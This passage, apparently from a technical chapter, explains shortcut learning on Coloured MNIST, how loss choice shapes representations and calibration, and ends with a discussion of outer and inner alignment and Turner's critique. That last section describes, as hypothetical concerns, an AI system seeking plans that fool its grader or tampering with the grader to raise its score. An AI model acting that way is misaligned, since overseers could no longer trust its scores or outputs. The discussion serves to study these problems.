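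Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the logits. For two classes and a score s, the loss becomes

ln(1 + exp(−s)) + (λ/2)s².

The penalty discourages the very large scores that an easy feature can produce. On Coloured MNIST, it raised test accuracy from 23.7% with ordinary training to 68.4%. The network's answers on blank coloured images showed that it had still learned colour, but it was less confident about colour, and its predictions usually followed shape. The formula doesn't fully explain this result, because the penalty shrinks scores without changing their sign. A classifier that minimised the expected penalised loss would therefore still follow colour over shape, so the gain must depend partly on the course of training and the chosen settings.

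*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) argues that a larger learning rate makes networks less dependent on shortcuts. It focuses on data where the intended feature predicts every training label but the shortcut doesn't predict all of them. In Coloured MNIST, however, the shortcut predicts the training labels better than the intended feature does.

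### Missing or merely unused

As with the house numbers, the right repair depends on whether the hidden layers lack the intended feature or the output layer gives it too little weight. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on pictures in which colour, shape and texture could vary separately. When colour and shape predicted the label equally well, a linear probe could read colour almost perfectly from the trained network but did much worse on shape. In some layers it read shape less accurately than from an untrained network, so training had removed some of the shape information present at the start. When shape and texture were the two predictors, the network favoured shape. In both cases it favoured the feature that was easier to read before training.

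In a second experiment, which used lists of zeros and ones instead of pictures, the network preferred an easy feature that matched the label 80% of the time to a hard one that matched it 90% of the time. Probes could recover the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did hardly any better. The network therefore seemed not to represent the hard feature when it wasn't using it.

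Kirichenko and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion from a variant of the digit-and-photograph experiment. They placed a 0 or 1 above a picture that was harder to classify, which was another digit (7 or 9), a coat or dress, or a car or truck. The lower picture determined the label, and the upper digit matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of upper and lower picture. When the upper digit matched the label in every training image, the network's worst-group accuracy was zero. Yet a linear classifier trained on that network's activations, using images with every combination equally common, could tell 7s from 9s and coats from dresses with high accuracy. It did not reach high accuracy on cars and trucks.

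A control experiment weakens this evidence. Kirichenko and colleagues trained another network on the 0s and 1s without the lower pictures. A linear classifier on its activations still separated 7s from 9s with 92.5% accuracy and coats from dresses with 92.1%, but cars from trucks with only 61.4%. Features that distinguish a 0 from a 1 are apparently useful for other simple shapes, so a linear classifier's high accuracy at 100% correlation doesn't show that the original network learned the lower picture from its labels.

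The results with 99% of the training images matched are more convincing. With the other 1% mismatched, all three kinds of lower picture became almost as readable as in a network trained without the shortcut. This may be because rare counterexamples can supply most of the gradient, as in the calculation with two features.

How readable a feature is may also be a poor guide to how much the network relies on it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which builds on Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, reports that representations are biased toward some features by factors such as when the network learned them.

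### Finding the shortcut

Suppose an engineer has trained a network on the coloured digits and knows only that it gets 87% of the training images right. Testing it on a random sample of new images from the same source wouldn't reveal that it relies on colour, because colour would still match the label in most of them. The engineer has to break the correlation, for example by recolouring the test digits at random so that half the digits with each label are red and half are green.

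Average accuracy on these images can still mislead. A classifier that relied only on colour would get 50%, the same as guessing, but splitting the results by group would show that it is right on every image whose colour matches its label and wrong on every other one. A classifier that used only shape would get 75% in both groups. Results for small groups are uncertain, however. In a group of 56 images, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

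This test requires someone to suspect colour first. If nobody does, the images with the highest loss are worth checking, because a network that relies on colour will have its highest losses on digits in the unexpected colour. Just Train Twice, a method that Kirichenko and colleagues include in their comparisons, uses a first network to find likely counterexamples without knowing the shortcut, then gives them more weight when training a second network. It still uses images with known groups to choose its settings. A high loss can also come from a wrong label, and many labels in Coloured MNIST are wrong.

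The engineer can then probe the frozen hidden layer for both colour and shape. Colour and shape must also be uncorrelated in the images used to train the probes, or the shape probe could succeed by using colour. The shape probe should predict the true digit group, not the noisy label, and its accuracy should be compared with that of a probe trained on an untrained copy of the network. If the probe can recover shape, retraining the output layer may be enough. Otherwise, the hidden layer needs different training.

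### New data

If the engineer knows the shortcut and can remove it from the images, doing so is the simplest remedy. Training on greyscale images brought test accuracy to 73.0%, close to the 75% limit. Most shortcuts are harder to remove, so engineers usually add images that break the correlation between the shortcut and the label.

For Coloured MNIST, a short calculation shows how many images this takes. Colour stops deciding the ideal classifier's answers once it matches the label in fewer than 75% of the training images. If M new images with random colours join N old ones, this requires

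(0.85N + 0.5M)/(N + M) < 0.75, or M > 0.4N.

With 50,000 original images, that is more than 20,000 new ones. If colour matched the label in only 10% of the new images, as in the test set, about 7,700 would be enough. These numbers are high because shape is an unreliable predictor here. With clean labels, only shape would fit every image, so far fewer counterexamples could be enough, as the results with 1% mismatched images suggest.

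Simply pooling narrow datasets can make matters worse by creating a shortcut that none of them contains, as *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) proves. For example, if one source has low digits on white paper and another has high digits on yellow paper, paper colour is constant within each source but predicts whether a digit is low or high in the combined data. The study also shows that more overlap between the sources limits the shortcut's strength.

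Recent results support training on new data, though this can lower accuracy on data like the original. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes two models that answer questions about images. Training on more kinds of shortcut examples improved their accuracy on kinds they hadn't seen, but lowered it on ordinary images. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) covers models that learn which of two answers people prefer, and adds pairs of equally good answers to their training data. Adding 100 carefully selected ties raised accuracy from 71.0% to 80.2% on data where the shortcut carries no information. Adding all the available ties lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 84.2% on data like the original training set. Some drop in accuracy on such data is to be expected, because the shortcut does help to predict it.

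### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues call their version of last-layer retraining Deep Feature Reweighting. They trained each network in the usual way, then replaced its last layer with a new one trained on held-out examples, with equal numbers from every group. The shortcut no longer predicts the label in this balanced data, so relying on it does not reduce the new layer's loss. They averaged ten such layers, each trained on a different balanced sample with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.

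The method was tested on four standard tasks, each with a shortcut that a classifier can learn. In telling waterbirds from landbirds, the shortcut is the background. In telling blond hair from other hair colors, it is the person's gender. In judging how two sentences relate, it is the presence of words such as "never". In detecting toxic comments, it is the mention of groups such as Muslims or women.

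| Task | Worst group, before and after | Average, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Hair colour | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

These results take minutes to obtain and are about as good as the best methods that retrain the whole network. But the networks were first trained on large general collections of images or text, so they may have learned the intended features then. Experiments without this earlier training, including those with the paired pictures, gave similar results except for cars and trucks at perfect correlation.

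Retraining only the output layer can't add features that the hidden layers lack. ImageNet classifiers tend to classify by texture when it conflicts with shape, and the network Kirichenko and colleagues used classified by shape in only 21.4% of such cases. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them gave 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group, but the classifier remains susceptible to shortcuts.

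### Penalising unstable features

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted to avoid the shortcut without anyone having to name it. Their method, invariant risk minimisation, uses the difference between the two training sets. Colour matches the label in 80% of one and 90% of the other, whereas the relation between shape and label is the same in both. They therefore looked for a representation on which a single output layer is the best possible for every training set. In its practical form, the method minimises

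Σ [ L_e(f) + λ (d/dw L_e(w·f) at w = 1)² ], summing over the training sets e.

Here f is the network's score, L_e is the average cross-entropy on set e, and w rescales the score. The derivative is zero when no slight rescaling would lower the loss on that set.

The best classifier that uses only colour gives scores of +1.73 and −1.73, which correspond to a probability of 0.85. That is too high for the first set and too low for the second, so the derivatives are 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.80) = 0.087 and 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.90) = −0.087. For shape, the right probability is 0.75 in both sets, so both derivatives are zero. The squared derivatives for colour add up to only 0.015, so the method needs a large λ. *Fishr* (2021) reports that Arjovsky and colleagues used about 91,000, chosen in a random search over 50 combinations of settings.

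With this penalty, test accuracy rose from 17.1% to 66.9%, and training accuracy fell to 70.8%. Arjovsky and colleagues proved guarantees for linear models but acknowledged that they couldn't extend them to nonlinear models such as neural networks. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) later applied the published code to another coloured version of MNIST and found it no better than ordinary training, although training on greyscale images worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that the method failed most clearly when colour was the stable feature and the digit was the unstable one. The original success may therefore have depended partly on which feature was stable.

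The original comparison also favours the invariance penalty, because researchers chose the settings using the test set with reversed colours. Pezeshki and colleagues point this out and say the same of their own results. An engineer with labelled images like those could use them to retrain the output layer directly. Invariance penalties are most attractive when no such images exist, but then the engineer has no way to tell which value of λ works.

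### Training classifiers to disagree

Training several networks separately and combining their answers doesn't solve the problem. When Shah and colleagues tried this, every network relied on the easy feature, so their combined answers didn't use the harder ones either. Adversarial training also didn't make their networks use the harder features.

A more deliberate approach is to train several classifiers that all fit the training labels but must differ. Kirichenko and colleagues list work along these lines by Teney, Lee, Pagliardini and others. For the digit-and-photograph pairs, one version would use unlabelled images in which the digit and photograph no longer match. Two classifiers would both have to predict the training labels, but an added loss term would be lower when they disagreed on the mismatched images. If the first classifier followed the digit, the second could lower its loss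 by following the photograph.

However, the disagreement term doesn't specify which difference matters. The second classifier could satisfy it by following the digit on matched images and reversing its answer whenever the halves conflict. On two-class data, that gives the same answers as following the photograph. If the images contained several other predictive features, the classifier might learn any of them. On Coloured MNIST, a classifier that uses shape also has a higher training loss than one that uses colour, so the engineer has to accept a worse fit. Someone must still choose between the finished classifiers, and this requires at least a few labelled images in which the features conflict, because training scores don't show which one uses the right feature.

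## Changing the loss to change what is learned

Adversarial training and the loss for non-digits kept the cross-entropy formula and changed the images or the targets. An engineer can also replace the formula and keep the data and network. This often hardly changes accuracy, but it can change the last-layer representation a great deal.

### Squared error

Squared error compares each logit directly with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, without a softmax. For C classes it is

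loss = (1/C) [ (z_y − 1)² + Σ z_k² ], summing over the wrong classes k.

For the logits (2, 1, 0), with the first class correct, the squared-error loss is 0.667 and its derivatives are (0.667, 0.667, 0). Under cross-entropy the derivatives are (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090), so training raises the correct logit, whereas squared error lowers it because 2 is above its target of 1, even though the network's answer is right. Squared error reaches zero at (1, 0, 0), so training doesn't keep enlarging the logits as it does under cross-entropy. Squared error can also recover true probabilities, because if class k is correct with probability p_k, the expected loss is lowest when the logit z_k equals p_k.

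Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, compared squared error with cross-entropy on 28 tasks in language, speech and vision. They kept the settings that other researchers had chosen for cross-entropy, except for the learning rate and, for most tasks with many classes, the scale of the targets. Squared error was at least as accurate on 22 of the 28 tasks, including several ties such as MNIST, where both losses gave 97.7%. Its clearest gains were in language and speech. Cross-entropy did slightly better on photographs, mainly because of one network, EfficientNet, which scored 77.0% on ImageNet with cross-entropy and 74.6% with squared error.

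These results suggest that a digit network's accuracy doesn't depend on cross-entropy in particular, but they don't show whether the two losses produce equally useful representations.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing keeps cross-entropy but moves a small share α of each target to a uniform guess:

t′_k = (1 − α)t_k + α/C.

With ten digits and α = 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct digit and 0.01 for each of the others. The derivative for each logit becomes q_k − t′_k. In the three-class example with α = 0.1, this makes little difference at first, but the direction reverses once the logits are large:

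| Logits | Derivatives, ordinary labels | Derivatives, smoothed labels |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090) | (−0.268, 0.211, 0.057) |
| (8, 4, 0) | (−0.018, 0.018, 0.0003) | (0.048, −0.015, −0.033) |

In the second row, smoothing lowers the correct logit and raises the wrong ones, the lowest fastest, which evens out the wrong logits. For a digit, the training loss is lowest when all nine wrong logits are ln(0.91/0.01), or 4.51, below the correct one, even if the digit is a 4 that looks like a 9.

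In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) plotted the last-layer activations of several image networks trained with and without label smoothing. With ordinary labels, the training images of a class formed a broad cluster, and some poodle images lay closer than others to the images of tench, a kind of fish. With smoothed labels, the clusters were much tighter and this variation in distance almost vanished.

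Distillation depends on exactly this kind of variation, and an MNIST experiment shows the cost:

| Teacher's training | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels with dropout | 0.67% | 0.74% |
| Smoothed labels without dropout | 0.59% | 0.91% |

The better teacher produced the worse student, but the comparison is confounded because only the first teacher used dropout. Müller and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where students of teachers trained with smoothing did no better than students trained directly on smoothed labels, and sometimes did worse. They also estimated how much information the difference between two logits contained about which of 600 training images, from two classes, the network had received. Late in training, the estimate was only slightly above ln 2, the value it would have if the difference identified only the class.

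*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reproduces the tight clusters but disputes that label smoothing only removes information. It argues that tightening the clusters also moves similar classes further apart, which makes them easier to distinguish. Both effects can occur together, so the wider gap may help a student model separate two kinds of poodle even though the student can't recover how fish-like a particular poodle looks.

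### A separate yes-or-no loss for each class

Softmax makes the classes compete for one unit of probability. The alternative is to turn each logit into its own probability with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and add up ten yes-or-no losses:

loss = ln(1 + exp(−z_y)) + Σ ln(1 + exp(z_k)), summing over the wrong classes k.

This loss, binary cross-entropy, has the derivative σ(z_k) − t_k for each logit, which gives (−0.119, 0.731, 0.500) for the logits (2, 1, 0). The derivatives for the wrong logits are much larger than under softmax because binary cross-entropy compares those logits with zero instead of with the correct logit. For the same reason, adding 5 to all three logits leaves the softmax loss at 0.408 but raises binary cross-entropy from 2.13 to 11.01.

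The difference matters most once the network classifies an image correctly. At logits of (16, 8, 0), the softmax derivatives all have a magnitude of about 0.0003 or less. The yes-or-no loss still has a derivative of 0.9997 for the second logit and 0.5 for the third, so training continues to lower both logits.

In *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue that softmax cross-entropy suits classification and the yes-or-no loss suits feature learning. Correct classification requires only that each image's correct logit exceed its other logits. They define good features as those that, across the whole dataset, place images of the same class close together and far from other classes. They derive the yes-or-no loss from this definition, with each class's bias acting as a threshold that all images share.

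Li and colleagues fix the length of every representation and every class's weight vector at 1, multiply their products by a scale γ, and let the optimiser place the representations freely. Under these assumptions, both losses are still lowest at neural collapse, but training approaches it at different speeds. On MNIST with γ = 2, a ResNet-18 came within a small tolerance of neural collapse after 28 passes through the data with softmax and 24 with the yes-or-no loss. With γ = 9, it took 1,448 passes with softmax and 53 with the yes-or-no loss.

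Accuracy on new images also depended on the scale γ. On CIFAR-10 with γ = 64, both losses fitted every training image, and test accuracy was 77.5% for softmax and 82.5% for the yes-or-no loss. With γ = 2, softmax was more accurate, at 79.0% compared with 76.8%. Each of these figures comes from a single network. The yes-or-no loss was also slightly better at separating familiar classes from unfamiliar ones. On MNIST, for example, the chance of scoring a familiar image above an unfamiliar one was 98.6% with softmax and 99.2% with the yes-or-no loss.

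### Supervised contrastive loss

A contrastive loss has no logits and works on the representations directly. In the supervised version, each image i in a batch has a representation r_i of length 1, and the loss for that image is the average, over the other images p with the same label, of

−ln [ exp(r_i · r_p / τ) / Σ exp(r_i · r_a / τ) ], summing over all other images a.

The temperature τ controls how strongly the most similar images dominate. After this training, the engineer usually freezes the representation and trains a linear output layer on it.

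The arithmetic is the same as for softmax, with images in place of classes. Suppose a batch contains three other images, whose similarities to image i, divided by τ, are 2, 1 and 0. If only the first shares its label, the loss is 0.408 and the derivatives are the same as in the softmax case. If the first two share it, the loss is 0.908 and the derivatives are (0.165, −0.255, 0.090). Training then lowers the similarity to the nearest image of the same class and raises the similarity to the farther one. The loss favours equal similarity to every image of the class, so it also favours tight clusters.

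On ImageNet, with the same network and the same method of altering the training images, accuracy was 77.9% with softmax cross-entropy, 78.8% with supervised contrastive loss and 78.9% with the yes-or-no loss. The contrastive figure comes from an earlier paper, where the network was trained for 700 passes through the data, more than twice as many as for the other two losses. Since the yes-or-no loss did as well, the gain over cross-entropy doesn't seem to require comparing pairs of images.

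### Better accuracy, less reusable features

That comparison comes from *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a larger study of how losses affect representations. The researchers trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine losses, including cross-entropy with various added penalties. They then froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its last-layer representation for each of eight other photo datasets, covering subjects such as foods, flowers and car models. This measures transfer, which is how useful the representation is for classes the original labels didn't cover.

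They also measured how far each loss separates the classes:

R² = 1 − d_within / d_total.

Here d_within is the average distance between two images of the same class, and d_total is the average distance between two images from any classes. Distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two images' representations. If images in the same class are 0.2 apart on average and images overall are 0.8 apart, R² is 0.75. R² reaches 1 when the representations within each class all point in the same direction, as in neural collapse.

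The table shows five of the nine losses. Cosine softmax is cross-entropy where each logit is the cosine between the representation and the class's weights, divided by a temperature, plus a bias.

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | R² | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy on car models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 76.9% | 60.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 75.2% | 54.8% |
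| Yes-or-no per class | 77.9% | 0.427 | 75.7% | 56.1% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 71.3% | 36.7% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 56.3% | 15.3% |

All the alternatives except squared error were significantly more accurate than cross-entropy on ImageNet, by at most one percentage point. All eight alternatives separated the classes more than cross-entropy did, but their features were worse on most of the other collections. Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy was −0.93. A penalty on large logits, similar to the one proposed against gradient starvation, raised ImageNet accuracy to 77.7% but lowered accuracy on car models to 48.3%.

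Nine losses differ in many ways, so the correlation alone doesn't show that separation is to blame. A second experiment varied one number, the temperature of cosine softmax:

| Temperature | ImageNet accuracy | R² | Accuracy on car models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.236 | 62.9% |
| 0.02 | 77.0% | 0.358 | 58.5% |
| 0.04 | 77.6% | 0.562 | 45.1% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.770 | 25.7% |

ImageNet accuracy stays the same between the last two rows, while accuracy on cars falls by almost 20 points. This is better evidence that separation itself, or something closely correlated with it, makes the features less reusable.

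The exception was a collection of 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 of which are also ImageNet classes. Slightly greater class separation helped there. Greater separation also helped when Kornblith and colleagues relearned the original 1,000 classes from 40,000 images. They describe representations with greater separation as overfitted to the training classes rather than to the training images. The alternative losses also did slightly better than cross-entropy in almost all tests on unusual pictures of the original classes, such as sketches. A loss can therefore make a classifier more robust to unusual pictures of familiar classes while making its representation less useful for a new task.

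The damage is also confined to the end of the network, as representations in the first two thirds of the layers were similar whatever the loss. When Kornblith and colleagues trained all the weights on the new task, accuracy at identifying car models ranged only from 91.2% to 91.8% across the nine losses. They tested two types of convolutional network, both trained on ImageNet, and note that larger datasets with more classes could reduce the trade-off.

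### What a tight cluster leaves out

In the extreme case of this trade-off, a digit network collapses completely, so that every image of a given digit produces the same 128 activations. A new classifier trained on those activations can't tell slanted 4s from upright ones, or open-topped 4s from closed ones. If the ten digits are equally common, the layer can carry at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of information about an image, all of it about which digit the label names.

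Real networks stop short of this, especially on new images. The remaining spread within a class holds the other information, as with the airplanes and dogs that stayed apart under a shared label. Cross-entropy doesn't reward keeping this information, but seems to remove it more slowly than the alternatives do, which is a weak basis for a general concept. Kornblith and colleagues likewise see no inherent reason why cross-entropy's features should be the best for transfer.

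The result also qualifies the claim that the yes-or-no loss suits feature learning. Li and colleagues define good features as compact and well separated, which is sensible for recognising faces or rejecting unfamiliar classes. But the same property is a disadvantage when the features are reused on different classes.

### Calibration in practice

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right on 90% of the images to which it gives 90% confidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts images into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of images. A low value doesn't by itself show that a classifier is useful. On a balanced set of digits, a program that gave every digit a probability of 0.1 for every image would score zero, because it would be right 10% of the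 time.

Expected cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, but networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly are usually overconfident on new images. The simplest fix is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number T, chosen on held-out images, and doesn't change the network's answers. With T = 2, logits of (8, 4, 0) become (4, 2, 0), and the top probability falls from 0.98 to 0.87.

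Müller and colleagues found that label smoothing works about as well on CIFAR-100. It cut the calibration error from 0.150 to 0.024, and temperature scaling cut it to 0.021. Kornblith and colleagues measured both remedies on ImageNet:

| Loss | Calibration error | Calibration error after scaling | Cross-entropy on new images after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.917 |
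| Label smoothing | 0.016 | 0.044 | 0.941 |
| Yes-or-no per class | 0.044 | 0.019 | 0.914 |
| Cosine softmax | 0.066 | 0.043 | 0.895 |

Without any adjustment, label smoothing gives the best calibration. Temperature scaling then makes its calibration error worse, because T was chosen to minimise cross-entropy rather than calibration error. On MNIST, smoothing with α = 0.1 might well make a network underconfident. If the network learned to give its answers a probability of 0.91 and was right 98% of the time, it would be underconfident by 7 percentage points.

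### Forgetting an earlier task

A network may also lose a concept when it trains on something new, for example when it learns the digits 0 to 4 first and 5 to 9 afterwards. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, study this in a simplified model. Each feature i, such as a closed loop, has a strength f_i in the image and a direction φ_i in the activations. The output is ŷ = w · Σ f_i φ_i. With a squared-error loss of ½(ŷ − y)², one training step on the new task changes a feature's direction by

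−η (ŷ − y) f_i w.

A feature that never occurs in the new task has f_i = 0 and stays unchanged unless weight decay shrinks it. Features that occur in both tasks but count towards opposite answers are most at risk.

Masip and colleagues distinguish two kinds of damage to a feature. In the first, the feature's direction rotates towards another feature's or fades until later layers can't separate the two, and the information is lost. In the second, the direction changes but stays distinct, so only the old output weights are wrong, and retraining them repairs the damage. They also found in experiments with the model that depth makes forgetting worse.

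For two-class cross-entropy, the same derivation gives −η (q − t) f_i w, where q is the predicted probability and t the label. The change has the same direction but a different size. The two losses differ more clearly at the outputs for missing classes. While the network trains on 5 to 9, cross-entropy's derivative for the logit of 3 is q₃, which is always positive, so each step pushes that logit further down, as happened to the student that never saw a 3. Under squared error, the push stops when the logit reaches zero. This suggests that squared error has an advantage at the output layer, but the formulas don't show which loss better preserves the hidden layers.

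### Routing gradients instead of changing the loss

Gradient routing leaves the loss as it is and controls which weights each example may update. The training step becomes

w ← w − η · m · ∂L/∂w,

where m is 1 if the current image may change that weight and 0 if it may not. The network's outputs and loss for the image are the same as before. To a first approximation a small step still can't raise the loss on that image, because each weight either moves downhill or stays put.

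In one informal demonstration on MNIST, the experimenter trained a variational autoencoder with its standard loss, which contains no digit labels. The experimenter used the labels only to decide where to block gradients, and different parts of the compressed code came to specialise in different digits.

The labels determined which gradients to block, so they imposed the structure found in the network, and that structure is not evidence that the network discovered digits. One could get something similar by training ten autoencoders, one per digit, and joining them together, although the routed network's early layers can share computation across digits, and the digit can be read from its code. The value of routing is that it lets an engineer choose where in the hidden layer a concept ends up, which cross-entropy does not specify.

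### Which loss to try

| Aim | Loss to try first | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated probabilities | Cross-entropy or the yes-or-no loss, with temperature scaling; label smoothing if no held-out images are available | Good for new photographs from the same source; it doesn't cover shifted images |
| Features for reuse in a frozen network | Plain cross-entropy, without label smoothing or heavy penalties on the last layer | Strong for networks trained on ImageNet, untested here for digits; the choice hardly matters if all the weights will be retrained |
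| Accuracy alone | The yes-or-no loss or cosine softmax for photographs; squared error is worth a trial for language and speech | Consistent but small gains, under one point on ImageNet, and a tie between squared error and cross-entropy on MNIST |

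## What the digit case shows about specifying goals for AI systems

Developers of larger AI systems face a version of the digit engineer's problem. They want a system with a general aim, such as giving honest and useful answers, but they can train it only on outputs that a person or a program can score. Researchers who work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, disagree about whether the loss has to describe the goal, and some have used a digit classifier to argue the point.

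### Outer and inner alignment

The usual vocabulary comes from Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who split alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means that the loss matches the designers' intended goal. Inner alignment means that the trained system's own objective matches the loss. Inner alignment applies to mesa-optimisers, their term for trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective. Hubinger later defined a loss as outer aligned if the designers would want a model that optimises for it, and inner alignment as the problem of finding a training method that produces a model that does so, along with reasons to trust that method.

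He has also given a stricter test, under which a loss is outer aligned if all models that are optimal for it, given perfect optimisation and unlimited data, are aligned. Cross-entropy on MNIST passes this test if the designers only want a reader of MNIST-like digits, because every optimal network gives the true label probabilities on such images. It fails if they also care how the network classifies a letter K, because an optimal network can give any answer there. Inner alignment hardly applies to the digit network, because it just computes ten logits and doesn't search for anything.

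The division can also be unclear for systems that do plan. Alex Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as saying that one generally can't label one part of a system outer alignment and another part inner. Christiano finds the terms most useful for a strategy of first writing down an objective that captures what people want, then training a system that pursues only that objective.

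### The chisel and the statue

Turner thinks this strategy makes the problem harder than it needs to be. He points out that the network never receives the loss as an input, so the loss affects it only by changing the weights. He compares the loss to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves. Similarly, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws, even though that isn't the final goal.

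A digit network can learn to classify well from a loss that doesn't exactly match that goal. Label smoothing trains a network towards probabilities that nobody believes for a clear digit, yet it can slightly improve accuracy. In the subliminal learning experiments, the student learned to read digits from a loss that didn't involve digits, but only because it shared its starting weights with a teacher whose loss measured digit classification.

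Turner's other objection applies even if the two-step strategy succeeds. Suppose an AI system chooses plans by how many diamonds an expert would expect each plan to produce. If the system cares only about this score, it has a reason to look for plans that the expert overrates. Turner is 95% confident that any such grader for real-world tasks can be fooled in ways that have nothing to do with its purpose. A system that can act on the physical world might also get a higher score by tampering with the grader than by making diamonds. He would rather train a system that cares about diamonds directly, and he cites people as evidence that learning can produce this. The brain learns partly from internal reward signals, but a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not trying to maximise those signals.

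Part of the confusion, in Turner's view, comes from using the word "loss" in four ways:

| Use of "loss" | Example from the digit network |
|---|---|
| The computation that runs during training | The loss changed the weights |
| The mathematical function | The loss is convex in the logits |
| Something that represents a goal | The loss is aligned with reading digits |
| Something an agent cares about | The network wants a low loss |

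He would keep the first two uses and drop the third. The fourth needs to be stated more precisely, because an agent that "cares about low loss" might want to predict labels accurately or might want a small number in the computer's memory, and these goals lead to very different behaviour.

In a dialogue in Turner's essay, an imagined defender of outer alignment argues that engineers can reward a chess program for winning without working out what each reward will teach it. Turner agrees, because the program has access to the whole board and a simple rule determines who has won. The defender adds that engineers control a reward function much more precisely than they control what a network learns from it. Turner grants this too, and he doubts that anyone will have a precise theory of what a given loss produces by the time one is needed. But he replies that the two-step strategy doesn't avoid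 the difficulty, because training a system to pursue exactly one objective also requires knowing what training produces.

Critics have also argued that if training selects hard enough for high reward, it will eventually produce systems that pursue reward. Turner answers that people are a counterexample. This is some evidence, but brains differ from artificial networks in structure and training, and nobody has selected people for reward as intensively as an engineer could select networks.

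A more basic difficulty is that developers still need some way to judge the finished network, even if the training loss doesn't have to describe the goal. The Coloured MNIST researchers, for instance, used the test set with reversed colours to choose their settings. Such a check can be wrong in the same ways as a loss.

### Does a correct labelling function capture the goal?

The digit classifier came up in an online exchange in which Turner asked what it could mean for a loss or reward to capture what someone wants. Another researcher first proposed noughts and crosses, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a defeat and 0 otherwise. Turner accepted this reward for the abstract game but not for a machine playing it in the real world. The reward fails Hubinger's strict test there, because a machine that tampers with its score would also be optimal.

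The researcher then described a function that takes any 96 by 96 pixel greyscale image and returns the digit it shows, or X if it doesn't clearly show one. Nobody knows how to write this function, but the researcher claimed that it captures what people want from a classifier that reads digits through a camera of that resolution. A finite set of labeled images, and a loss computed from them, would capture this imperfectly. Training might not reach the lowest loss, and the network might fail on new images.

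Turner agreed that the function would provide exactly the right training updates, and that anyone who had it could use it as the classifier. But he said it doesn't represent the desire for good classification, because a desire is a different type of thing from a function that returns labels. When the researcher asked what type of thing a desire is, Turner said he didn't know, except that it isn't the same type of thing as a loss function.

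The best case for the researcher's position is that a digit reader affects the world only through its labels, so two people who agree on the right label for every possible image also agree on what the digit reader should do. And when annotators label crossed 7s as 4s, it seems natural to say that the resulting loss doesn't match what people want.

Turner's position is strongest when we separate the labelling function from the loss. A training loss uses the function's values on only a finite set of images, and even the lookup program can match those values. Even a complete list of correct labels would not determine how a network arrives at them. One system might recognise the digits, while another might predict which answers its supervisors will accept. The difference is harmless in a digit reader as long as both systems give the same labels, but it could matter a great deal in a system that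 also makes plans.

For digits, the researcher seems to have the better argument, because the labelling function captures the goal in every sense an engineer needs. Turner's claim about types is hard to assess while he can't say what type a desire has. But the example depends on two unusual features of digit reading. People can check almost any answer at a glance, and the answer is all they want from the system. Neither is true of an assistant that proposes a business plan or a research programme. A function that returned the true value of every plan would be at least as hard to write as the one for digits, and people often couldn't supply reliable examples of its outputs.

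### From digit concepts to goals

The digit case gives some hope that designers may not have to spell out everything they care about. Early writers on AI risk worried that a hand-written goal would leave out something essential. For example, a system built to maximise good experiences, with nothing like boredom, might repeat the best one forever. Networks that learn from data don't often fail in this particular way. Image generators produce faces with nostrils, and language models put English adjectives in the usual order, although nobody programmed either rule. A more carefully measured example is the network that separated airplanes from dogs even though both had the same label.

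Very large image models also show some sign of relying on features more like the ones people use. ViT-22B, a model with about 22 billion parameters, classified images by shape rather than texture in 87% of cases where the two conflicted, compared with 96% for people and 21.4% for the network in the last-layer experiments. It's unclear how much of this improvement comes from size and how much from changes in training.

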